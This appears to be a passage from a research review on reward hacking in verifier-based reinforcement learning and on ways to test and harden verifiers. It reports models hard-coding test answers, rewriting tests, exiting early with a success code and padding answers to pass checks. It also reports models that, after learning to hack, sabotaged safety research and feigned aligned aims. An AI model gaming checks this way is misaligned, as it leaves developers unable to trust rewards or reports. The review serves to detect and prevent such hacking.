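To detect shortcuts, Helff and colleagues run each answer a second time on a copy of the puzzle in which the objects have new names. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, while the colors stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the shortcut fails because the copy contains no train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one. Comparing answers with a reference rule would not work, because the same rule can take many forms.

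The renaming test also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 wrote one that classified a train as eastbound if it had any of several cars, each identified by name. The test would miss a list that described every eastbound train by its complete set of colors and other features, because renaming doesn't change these.

The benchmark contains 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 mini gave no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all the models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accounts for 368 of these, so the totals mostly describe one model. On the 250 hardest puzzles, the choice of verifier would change the ranking:

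| Model | Found a real rule | Shortcuts | Score with the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

GPT-5 nano would rank first under the usual verifier, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. When GPT-5 mini went from medium to high effort, its share of real rules rose by 21 percentage points and its share of shortcuts rose by 16.

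Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that they classify as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3. This comparison is only correlational, because the model families differ in many other ways. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. All three Olmo models were trained with RLVR, but two of them produced no shortcuts either. The third, Olmo 3.1 32B, had longer RLVR training than its predecessor and produced 13 shortcuts, which is consistent with RLVR causing shortcuts but doesn't establish it.

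A controlled training experiment provides stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, varying only the verifier between them. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzles, and the other had to pass the renamed versions. The researchers recorded both scores for each run, out of a maximum of 10.

In the run with the usual, weaker verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original puzzles then kept climbing while the score on the renamed ones leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in their verifiers, so the weaker one caused the shortcuts. The result comes from one run with each verifier, using one fairly small model and one type of puzzle. The score for real rules leveled off instead of falling,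 so the hacked share grew without the decline in true performance that a strict definition of reward hacking requires.

A cruder verifier had a more obvious effect in *LIFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow instructions. One run trained Qwen2.5-7B with a checker that tested only formal requirements, such as nested quotation marks, not whether the response answered the question. The median response shrank from 114 words to 18 in 390 steps. One response that received a full score was a string of quotation marks and numbers. By the end, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A run with the study's own reward produced no such responses, but its median response was at least 389 words long from the start, so the two runs probably differed in their prompts as well as their rewards.

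### Test suites with ordinary gaps

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether gaps in the MBPP test suite do similar damage. MBPP is a widely used collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a later extension, MBPP+, supplies about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Zhang ran this comparison with five random seeds, for 400 steps each.

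Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the threshold for harm before seeing any results. The threshold was a loss of 1.5 percentage points on 292 held-out problems, scored with the extra tests. The copy trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The original tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this had no detectable effect on ability. This appears to be the Python case that Gupta and Joshi cite as a flaw that policies did not exploit.

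The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Early in training, 14.5% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, and at the end 15.2% did. Some of these programs were correct and failed only because the extra tests contain errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and judged 1,342 of them, or 47.6%, to be wrong. By that judgment, about 7% of all accepted programs failed the extra tests and were wrong. This estimate depends on the audit's rules, and an earlier version of them gave 68.8% instead of 47.6%.

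The share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow, even though some updates reinforced only wrong programs. This happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, where every accepted program failed the extra tests. As Moya and colleagues put it, learning to pass the tests did not favor accepted errors over correct programs.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The untrained models made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs before training as after. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests the policy had not converged on one solution that happened to pass.

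The results replicated fairly well in two other models. Of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests, 45.4% were wrong for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 62.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. Their share did not grow in either model, even when Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps, but the 800-step experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points for Llama.

The main result offers limited reassurance because neither copy learned much. They improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on another set. The preregistered threshold allowed a loss of 1.5 points, which is more than half of these gains. The models were also small, and the training was short. On held-out problems with weak original tests, the copy trained on the extra tests led by 1.6 points, but with DeepSeek-Coder it trailed by 1.4, so these problems show no consistent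 sign of damage either.

Zhang could predict quite well on which problems training would reward wrong programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems with at least one such solution, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

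### Weakening an exact verifier in seven ways

Zhang's experiment measured correctness with a test suite that was itself flawed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every response. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that determined it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find exactly which features matter.

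The true score runs up to 1 and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the named features that matter, and recall is the share of the necessary features that the response names. Arunkumar and colleagues then weakened the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each version for 150 steps. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs:

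| What the verifier does | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Calculates the exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read which features the response names | 0.865 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
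| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last verifier led to reward hacking in the full sense. Adding features to a sufficient list leaves it sufficient, so the model learned to name more of them. In one run, the average number of features named rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. A typical late response named eight features when three determined the decision. In the other run, the weakened verifier scored the held-out responses at 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that ignored precision had a similar effect for the same reason. SIRL's bonus for binary variables has a related weakness.

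When the reward depended only on the decision, the model learned almost nothing and did not learn to cheat. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the rewards were equal and provided no training signal.

Random misreading also lowered the true score, but the weakened verifier's own score was even lower, so a designer would have seen that something was wrong. The error rates apply to each feature separately, so at 15% the verifier misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of responses. This is much more noise than a wrong verdict in 15% of cases.

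Training with the verifier that was missing a rule did no clear harm, although removing the most important rule changes about a tenth of all decisions. The verifier still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly, and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that it ranked the worse of two explanations higher 4% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check and 50% for the verifier that checks only the decision.

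In the original runs, this rate and the share of steps with a training signal together accounted for most of the damage. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated responses did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. However, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relationship after the runs finished, and its coefficients changed in the replications.

They repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with other software, settings and models. In all ten cases, the final true score was lower than with the exact verifier, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drop was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Preregistered tests ruled out the size of the trained adapter and numerical precision as explanations. There is good evidence that training with this verifier lowers the true score, but the size of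 the effect is uncertain.

The damage can also be hard to see in an average score. On explanations of real access policies, the hacked model still named nearly every feature. It nevertheless had the highest score of the models tested, though not by a significant margin, because the measure happened to favor long lists on those policies.

A likely explanation for why policies exploit some verifiers is that those verifiers have flaws that reward one simple habit on every problem. Naming more features always helps with the sufficiency check, and listing directions works on every train puzzle. Overrating alone cannot explain the exploitation, because the MBPP tests also overrate programs. The errors those tests accept differ from problem to problem, so a policy has no general trick to learn.

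### A few cheating examples in the training data

A policy must also find the trick before training can reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens, using an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 20 from 2, 3 and 7 with 2 × (3 + 7).

The model receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and can edit both. It can solve the problem, it can change the target to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or it can rewrite the test so that it always passes. All three earn the same reward. A separate program checks the expression against the original problem, so Khalifa and colleagues know exactly how often the model cheats.

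Of the eight models first trained with reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though cheating would have earned just as much reward.

Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as is common, and about 1.2% of these were cheats.

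After imitation, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had cheated when trained with reinforcement learning alone. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems. The rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

To test whether the cheating examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any experimental condition. For this model, fewer than 200 examples therefore made the difference between honest solutions and almost constant cheating. The condition that Moya and colleagues derived allows errors to grow from a small minority in this way.

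The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the target.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B without cleaning the data. Instructions not to touch the test reduced cheating to below 20%, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving any problems. Lowering the reward for cheating worked better, because the model continued to improve at the game. This remedy is easy to apply here because every cheat involves a forbidden change to a file. Comparing files reveals such a change, but it would not reveal an omitted constraint.

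*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game to test a reward that also favors responses resembling demonstrations. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, the trained model rarely cheated, and it solved nearly as many problems as a model trained on the true reward. The method depends on most demonstrations being honest, and the paper does not claim it always prevents hacking.

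Cheating learned in the game also appeared in ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models problems from HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, and showed them up to three tests for each. A language model then looked for solutions that stored the answers to those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with stored answers rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. This method differed from the one the models had practiced, which suggests that they had learned a more general tendency to cheat.

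These figures are less certain than those for the game, because the language model's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with human judgements. The share would also rise if the models solved fewer problems honestly and cheated no more often.

### Effects beyond the rewarded task

MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported much broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior that appears in unrelated situations after training on a narrow task. The researchers first taught a model about several reward hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on artificial documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the hacks worked.

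One hack ended the program with a success code before any test could fail. Another returned an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A third added a configuration file that changed how the test software reported its results. The model learned to use these hacks. In separate tests, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

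MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective countermeasures: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still hacks, but the hacking doesn't spread to other behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes it as the most reliable of the three.

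In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, since outsiders cannot train Anthropic's. They trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. For comparison, they ran the same training with the hacks disabled.

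When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most runs. Misalignment was less consistent. The most misaligned of these runs had misalignment rates between 4% and 6.4%, averaged over six tests. Training on artificial documents instead produced rates of up to 12.8%, but this came mainly from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for misconduct for its own benefit. One model did so in 65% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B changed very little when the prompt described the hacks, and became less misaligned when Golechha and colleagues combined the prompt with the documents. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

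The artificial documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misalignment did not come from reward hacking. Prompts that described the hacks also told the models not to use them. Rewarding hacks under these prompts therefore trained the models to disobey as well as to hack, which may have contributed to the other bad behavior.

Jose and Stastny came closer to the original result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would normally fail. Models that learned to hack did so almost every time and became more misaligned. Misalignment did not increase in models that never learned to hack. With inoculation prompting, models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as those that never learned to.

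They then tried to achieve the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model expressed a more favorable view of hacking, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behavior instead of removing it.

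Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misalignment, but whether it does depends heavily on the model and the training setup. The two replications also produced conflicting results on inoculation prompting, so it may not work on a new model.

### Comparable evidence for solver rewards

Most solver errors differ from these coding hacks in two ways. First, leaving the budget out of the tire formulation looks like an ordinary mistake, while ending a program early is plainly cheating. Second, ending a program early works on every problem with the same weakness, but leaving out a budget earns the reward only where the budget doesn't affect the optimal value.

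Omitted constraints therefore resemble the wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests more than the coding hacks. They may persist during training without becoming dominant. They also seem less likely to cause wider misalignment if Jose and Stastny are right that it depends on the model associating its behavior with wrongdoing. Zhang notes that natural errors do not resemble cheating, but did not test whether this matters.

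Solver rewards do not rule out more general hacks, such as printing a number without computing it or interfering with the probe. Such a trick would work on many problems, and the results from *Countdown-Code* suggest that a few examples in the imitation data could be enough to start the behavior.

No published experiment appears to have measured how the share of hacked outputs changes during training with a solver reward. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong formulations can earn PEARL's reward, but they "do not quantify this false-positive rate".

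The closest evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who assessed responses before and after OMSO training. More responses were fully correct after training, so that run was not reward hacking in the strict sense, but the share of hacked responses could have risen or fallen.

Audits of finished systems measure errors at only one point in time. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) had three experts examine 128 formulations of problems with uncertain data. Of the 58 formulations from an ordinary language model that returned the right value, 3 (about 5%) were structurally wrong. The paper's own system produced 62 formulations that returned the right value, and none were structurally wrong. The ordinary model's error rate is close to what Zhou and colleagues found for SIRL on linear problems, but neither audit compared a model before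 and after reinforcement learning.

Measuring this matters more when a model also produces its own training labels. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPT-Zero, in which one model both invents optimization problems and solves them. When proposing, the model writes a problem in words, along with a formulation and code, and a solver computes the label from the formulation. When solving, the model sees only the words and has to reach the same value.

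OPT-Zero's reward closes one gap in SIRL's. A program solves the written formulation separately from the code, so each has to produce the right value. However, the reward rules that Jiang and colleagues describe do not include a check that the proposer's words match its formulation. Suppose the model invents the tire problem and forgets in both roles that trips must be whole numbers. The label and the answer would both be 25, and training would reinforce the mistake. OPT-Zero performs about as well on standard benchmarks as methods that use curated data, so such errors have evidently not ruined it. But those benchmarks compare optimal values and would miss many of these errors.

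A direct test could follow the design of the experiment by Helff and colleagues. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same optimization problems, rewarding one copy when its formulation matches a single value and the other only when its formulation also matches after the data change. Experts would then need to examine samples of the accepted formulations from several points in training to see whether the share that are hacks grows only in the first copy.

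## Testing and hardening a verifier before training

Designers can find many accepted errors before training starts, because they can write wrong responses themselves and run the verifier on them. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the ways a response can fail the intended task, such as a missing constraint, a number printed without a solver run, or a program that works only on the visible tests.
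2. Generate wrong responses of each kind, along with correct responses in as many forms as possible.
3. Count the wrong responses that the verifier accepts and the correct ones that it rejects.
4. Add a check against the most common accepted error and repeat both counts.
5. Count once more on new responses that played no part in designing the check.

The correct responses matter because a verifier that rejects everything also has no accepted errors.

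### Three flawed verifiers

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied this kind of procedure to three deliberately flawed verifiers. One took the first number in a math response as its answer. Another checked only that a tool call (a short record that names a tool and fills in its settings) had the required fields. The last ran programs on visible tests and also accepted a program that just printed the expected text.

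A script generated wrong responses such as contradictory answers, calls to the wrong tool, and programs that stored the test answers. Over ten runs, the flawed verifiers accepted an average of 83% of the wrong math answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added checks one at a time. The starting counts in this test differ slightly from the averages:

| Verifier | Check added | Wrong responses still accepted |
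|---|---|---|
| Math answers | none | 83% |
| | require a marked final answer | 23% |
| | reject contradictory final answers | 23% |
| | allow only tiny numerical differences | 0% |
| Tool calls | none | 87% |
| | compare the tool's name | 75% |
| | compare the values | 37% |
| | reject extra fields | 25% |
| | reject duplicate fields | 12% |
| | reject records embedded in other text | 0% |
| Programs | none | 55% |
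| | compare returned values, not printed text | 26% |
| | add hidden tests | 0% |

The effect of a check depends on which checks run before it. Rejecting contradictory answers removed nothing once the verifier required a marked answer, but it might have removed many errors if it had run first. A designer should therefore test a check on its own before discarding it.

All the tool calls and programs in this test were wrong, so these counts cannot show whether the added checks also reject good responses. In a separate test with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones, the strict verifier classified all 20 correctly.

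Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them, so the result does not show whether it can recognize a wrong call.

Among the math checkers, the widely usable math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only under Ray's stricter rule. A narrower checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers in this sample, though during training the SymPy checker would reject any correct answer it could not parse.

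The flaws also appeared on reworded cases, where 51% of the math responses, 89% of the tool calls and 53% of the programs passed the flawed verifier but failed the strict one. To imitate training, Ray let a simple learning rule choose among a fixed set of response templates. With the flawed math verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the chosen responses.

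Ray planted the flaws in the main cases, which were all synthetic, and did not train a language model. Ray also designed the strict verifiers to reject the same kinds of error that the script produced, so their 0% rate applies only to those cases. The results support the method but do not show how often real verifiers have such flaws or how soon a language model would find them.

### Changing one condition at a time

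For a solver reward, designers can generate wrong responses by introducing errors into correct formulations. In software engineering, this is called mutation testing. Engineers make a small change to a correct program and run the tests on the result, called a mutant. The share of mutants that fail at least one test measures how thorough the tests are.

In *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025) adapted this method to optimization. They argue that changes to a single constraint are the hardest to detect, so tests that catch those should catch most larger errors too. This is a reasonable rule, although two errors can occasionally cancel out.

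They also derive a rough guide to how often tests catch a changed constraint in a linear problem. A constraint binds if the best plan uses it to the limit. If d of m constraints bind, and the tests catch every change to a binding constraint, then they catch a change to one randomly chosen constraint at least d/m of the time. If the tire problem allows fractional trips, the best plan has 12.5 trips of each kind. The tire requirement and the plane limit bind but the budget does not, so the guide gives a detection rate of at least two thirds.

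Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how often a value check misses such changes. They took 326 correct formulations of NL4OPT problems and made 6,947 mutants with one change each. These are some of the results:

| Change | Mutants | Optimal value unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a constraint | 846 | 42% |
| Swap two activities' coefficients in a constraint | 720 | 33% |
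| Drop a term from the objective | 647 | 15% |
| Swap the limits of two constraints | 693 | 12% |
| Reverse an inequality | 849 | 5% |
| Minimize instead of maximize, or the reverse | 326 | 1% |

Even with perfect labels, a reward based on the optimal value would give full credit to about two in five formulations with a deleted constraint. It would reject nearly all those with a reversed inequality, so a designer can concentrate on omissions and mixed-up coefficients. These rates do not predict how often a policy will exploit the reward in training, because it makes some of these errors far more often than others, and some deletions may be harmless.

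### Solving again with changed data

Many omissions that leave the optimal value unchanged become visible when the data change. In the tire problem, lowering the budget below $21,500 exposes a formulation that leaves it out. Other errors need other changes:

| Formulation | Original data | Budget of $21,400 | 201 tires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | infeasible | 26 |
| Budget left out | 26 | 26 | 26 |
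| Exactly the required number of tires | 26 | infeasible | infeasible |
| Minimize z subject to z ≥ 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The last column reveals the error in the formulation that requires an exact number of tires, because no combination of planes carrying 10 and trucks carrying 6 delivers exactly 201. The method resembles the renaming test for the train puzzles, except that changing the data here can also change the right answer.

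The first requirement is code that takes its data as input. Training problems usually state their numbers in the text, and a program with a budget of 22000 written into its code will ignore a new budget. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench4Opt, a benchmark whose prompts describe the parameters but leave their values in a separate file. A designer can then change the file and run the same program again. A policy that copies numbers into its code would fail even if its formulation was right for the original data, so the prompt must clearly state that the code has to read its values from the file.

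Second, each changed data set needs its own label, so developers must keep a reference formulation that a program can solve again. OMSO's developers had reference programs but discarded them after recording their values. These programs also need closer checking than before. If the reference omits the budget, its original label of 26 is still right, but it would also produce 26 for the $21,400 budget. The verifier would then reject the correct formulation and accept the faulty one.

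Designers without new labels can test how the optimal value responds when a problem's inputs change. For example, a larger budget should never make the best plan worse, and in a problem that only minimizes costs, the optimal value should be zero if all requirements fall to zero. Li and Hai built a set of such tests, which flagged none of their 326 correct formulations and detected 40.4% of the faulty mutants with the same optimal value as the original.

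These tests still need a reference formulation to catch the most important error, a missing constraint. When a reference confirmed that a change must make the problem infeasible, the tests caught all 270 of the affected deletions. With only the candidate formulation, they caught none of the 846 deletions, because nothing in the candidate showed that a constraint was missing.

A simpler rule shrinks a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the formulation if the objective changes by less than 5%. It wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct formulations, because a capacity may not affect the objective when another limit is tighter.

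Chosen changes to a problem's data work better than random data, which made more than 60% of the models infeasible in tests by Wang and colleagues. An "infeasible" label is a weak check, so each problem also needs changed data with a numerical answer. *OptiLoop* (2026) found that some formulations with structural errors still responded reasonably near the tested data, and it recommends testing a wider range.

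A policy could still omit a constraint that none of the changes affects. If the changes never vary, it could also learn a rule such as "report infeasible whenever the budget is below $22,000". Drawing new data during training makes such a rule harder to learn. Each extra data set adds a solver run for every response.

### Testing individual plans

Instead of solving again, a verifier can ask whether a formulation allows a particular plan. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, call this constraint injection. They replace the objective with a constant, add constraints that fix the plan, and let the solver decide whether the result is feasible. One plan meets all the conditions, and each of the others breaks exactly one kind. For the tire problem, the plans could be:

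| Planes and trucks | Condition broken | Correct formulation | Budget left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 15 | none | allows | allows |
| 13 and 13 | budget | forbids | allows |
| 20 and 0 | plane limit | forbids | forbids |
| 12 and 13 | tires | forbids | forbids |
| 12.5 and 12.5 | whole numbers | forbids | forbids |

Rejecting the feasible plan shows that a constraint is too strict, and accepting any of the infeasible plans shows that one is missing, even when the missing constraint doesn't affect the optimal value.

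Luo and colleagues used the check to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write Gurobi code for vehicle routing problems. Their reward gives 0.2 points if the code builds a valid model, 0.5 if the optimal value matches, and up to 0.3 in proportion to the share of plans the formulation classifies correctly. The tire formulation without the budget classifies four of five plans correctly, so it earns 0.94, compared with 1 for the correct formulation.

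Such a small difference may have little effect on training. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct response, one that omits the budget, and six that omit the whole-number requirement and receive a reward of 0.44 each. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +1.86 and the one without the budget +1.60, so it reinforces both. A designer could instead reward the optimal value only when the formulation classifies every plan correctly.

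The model trained with constraint injection solved 93% of 700 routing problems, compared with 89% for the model trained without it. The check also filtered the examples for the earlier imitation stage, and most of the four-point gap existed before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 4.6 points with the check and 3.4 without it, so the reward itself may account for only about one point of the gap. Luo and colleagues did not test the constraints in the model's final answers across the benchmark, so the result does not show how many omissions remained.

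The method needs expert work for each family of problems. Experts wrote a template for each type of routing problem, and the verifier has to know which variables in the policy's code represent the plan. The method can also miss a limit that is set to the wrong value. For example, a formulation whose budget is $500 too high still forbids a test plan that is $1,000 over the correct budget, so the test doesn't reveal the error. The method may also miss errors that appear only when several constraints interact.

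### Comparing whole formulations

A stricter reward compares the response's entire formulation with a reference. Wang and colleagues turn both into graphs of variables and constraints, as in the SemOPT study. Each node starts with a label based on its own data, and the test repeatedly updates that label using its neighbors' labels. The formulations match if both graphs end up with the same labels, each appearing the same number of times. The test is exact for a class of graphs that includes every reference in their benchmark. Because the test doesn't solve the problems, it took about 32 seconds on average even on large ones that no solver has yet solved.

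The comparison allows new names and a different order, but little else. A response that states the tire budget in hundreds of dollars, as 10x + 7y ≤ 220, describes the same plans but gives a different graph. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) tested its own implementation of this method on formulations by three language models. The implementation rejected 25, 8 and 18 formulations that provably allowed the same plans as the reference. In training, such rejections would teach the policy to copy the reference's style.

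An incorrect formulation can also pass. If two quantities in a problem happen to be equal, using one in place of the other gives the same graph as the correct formulation. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the graphs on five random data sets.

Tests that map the variables of one formulation to those of another allow more variety. EquivaMap has a language model propose the mapping, then checks whether feasible and optimal plans remain feasible and optimal under that mapping. Zhu and Xu instead use fixed rules to propose mappings, and try to prove that both formulations allow the same plans. Their rules cover renamed and reordered variables and a few other changes, but not replacing the number of truck trips, y, with t − x, where t is total trips and x is plane trips. Their method therefore could not confirm that a response written this way is correct.

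Their method often reaches no decision. Even after finding a map, it determined whether the plans were the same for only 41% of GPT-5.4's formulations, 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 53% of Qwen3.5's. As with Alive2, the designer has to decide how to score undecided cases. Strict value matching also produced no false acceptances in this test, so a designer should measure how many errors value matching misses before adding an equivalence test.

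*SOVER* (2026) points out that equivalent formulations can have different optimal values if one objective is a scaled version of the other. A test that compares only which plans are allowed and how the objective ranks them would accept a tire formulation that minimizes 2x + 2y, although its optimal value is 52.

Any error in the reference affects all these tests. ORSMT, the logical check by Zhang and colleagues, can instead turn individual statements in the problem text into conditions. For "$22,000 to spend", it would search for a plan that the formulation allows but that costs more than $22,000, such as 13 planes and 13 trucks. This can expose an omission that the written formulation and the code share. SemOPT's learned reward also compares a program with the text, but it gives a score instead of a proof. ORSMT leaves statements that it cannot translate undecided, and a mistranslated statement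 could let a wrong formulation pass.

### Counting features, solving separately and hiding tests

Counting features of a formulation takes much less work than proving equivalence. *SIRL-Qwen3-8B*, by theGuo, describes a model trained this way. SIRL here stands for Structural-Informed Reinforcement Learning and does not refer to the SIRL of Chen and colleagues. The reward gives 1 point for the right value, 1 for code that runs, 0.5 for the format, and up to 0.75 for matching the reference's structure. The structure score covers the direction of the objective, the numbers of variables, constraints, binary variables and integer variables, and whether there are quadratic terms.

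A tire formulation that omits the budget constraint is one constraint short, so it would lose part of the 0.75 points. Adding a meaningless constraint such as x + y ≥ 0 would restore the full score. A correct formulation with an extra variable for total trips would lose points.

Training raised accuracy on MAMO Complex from 26.6% to 35.0%, but accuracy on the other five benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. No comparison run left out the structure score, so the improvement may have come from the rest of the reward.

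Solving the optimization model in a separate process addresses tampering. The policy's program writes an LP file in the sandbox, and a trusted program outside reads the file, solves it and computes the reward. Printed numbers, false status messages and changes to the probe then have no effect on the reward. Zhu and Xu use a similar setup for proofs, in which the generated code exports a file and an independent checker verifies every proof without relying on a solver's status.

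A file that contains only "minimize z subject to z ≥ 26" would still earn the reward, as would a tire formulation that omits the budget. Requiring a file can also reduce the number of usable responses. GPT-5.4 produced a readable file in 334 of 346 attempts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 156, though the failures include ordinary crashes.

When a problem has few public tests, hidden tests help catch faulty programs that pass them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Problems in the CodeContests benchmark had an average of 1.9 public tests and 12 tests in all. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 20.7% failed the full set on CodeContests and 64.5% failed it on TACO, another benchmark.

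Training can fit a policy to hidden tests it never sees, because every reward carries some information about them. If the tests stay the same, training can favor programs that pass them but fail on untested inputs. The tests must also be inaccessible to the policy's code, which could otherwise read the expected answers. For solver rewards, undisclosed changes to the data serve the same purpose as hidden tests.

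### Penalizing failures only

When a check can prove a response wrong but cannot prove it right, a designer can use it only to penalize failures. Xu and colleagues call their version of this idea Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO). For a group of G responses, it minimizes

```
loss = (number accepted / G) × (1/G) × sum over rejected responses of
       (2/β) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)
```

where p is the response's probability under the policy, p_ref is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The penalty weakens once a rejected response has become less likely than it was originally. The first factor reduces the update when few responses pass and removes it when none does, because such a group gives no indication of what the policy should do instead.

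Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with partial checks and evaluated them with complete ones. For the smaller model, the average share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9% with NOPO and to 48.9% with GRPO. These runs used the same problems for training and evaluation. After the smaller model was trained on CodeContests, its average score on three other programming benchmarks rose from 23.7% to 29.5% with NOPO but fell slightly to 23.3% with GRPO.

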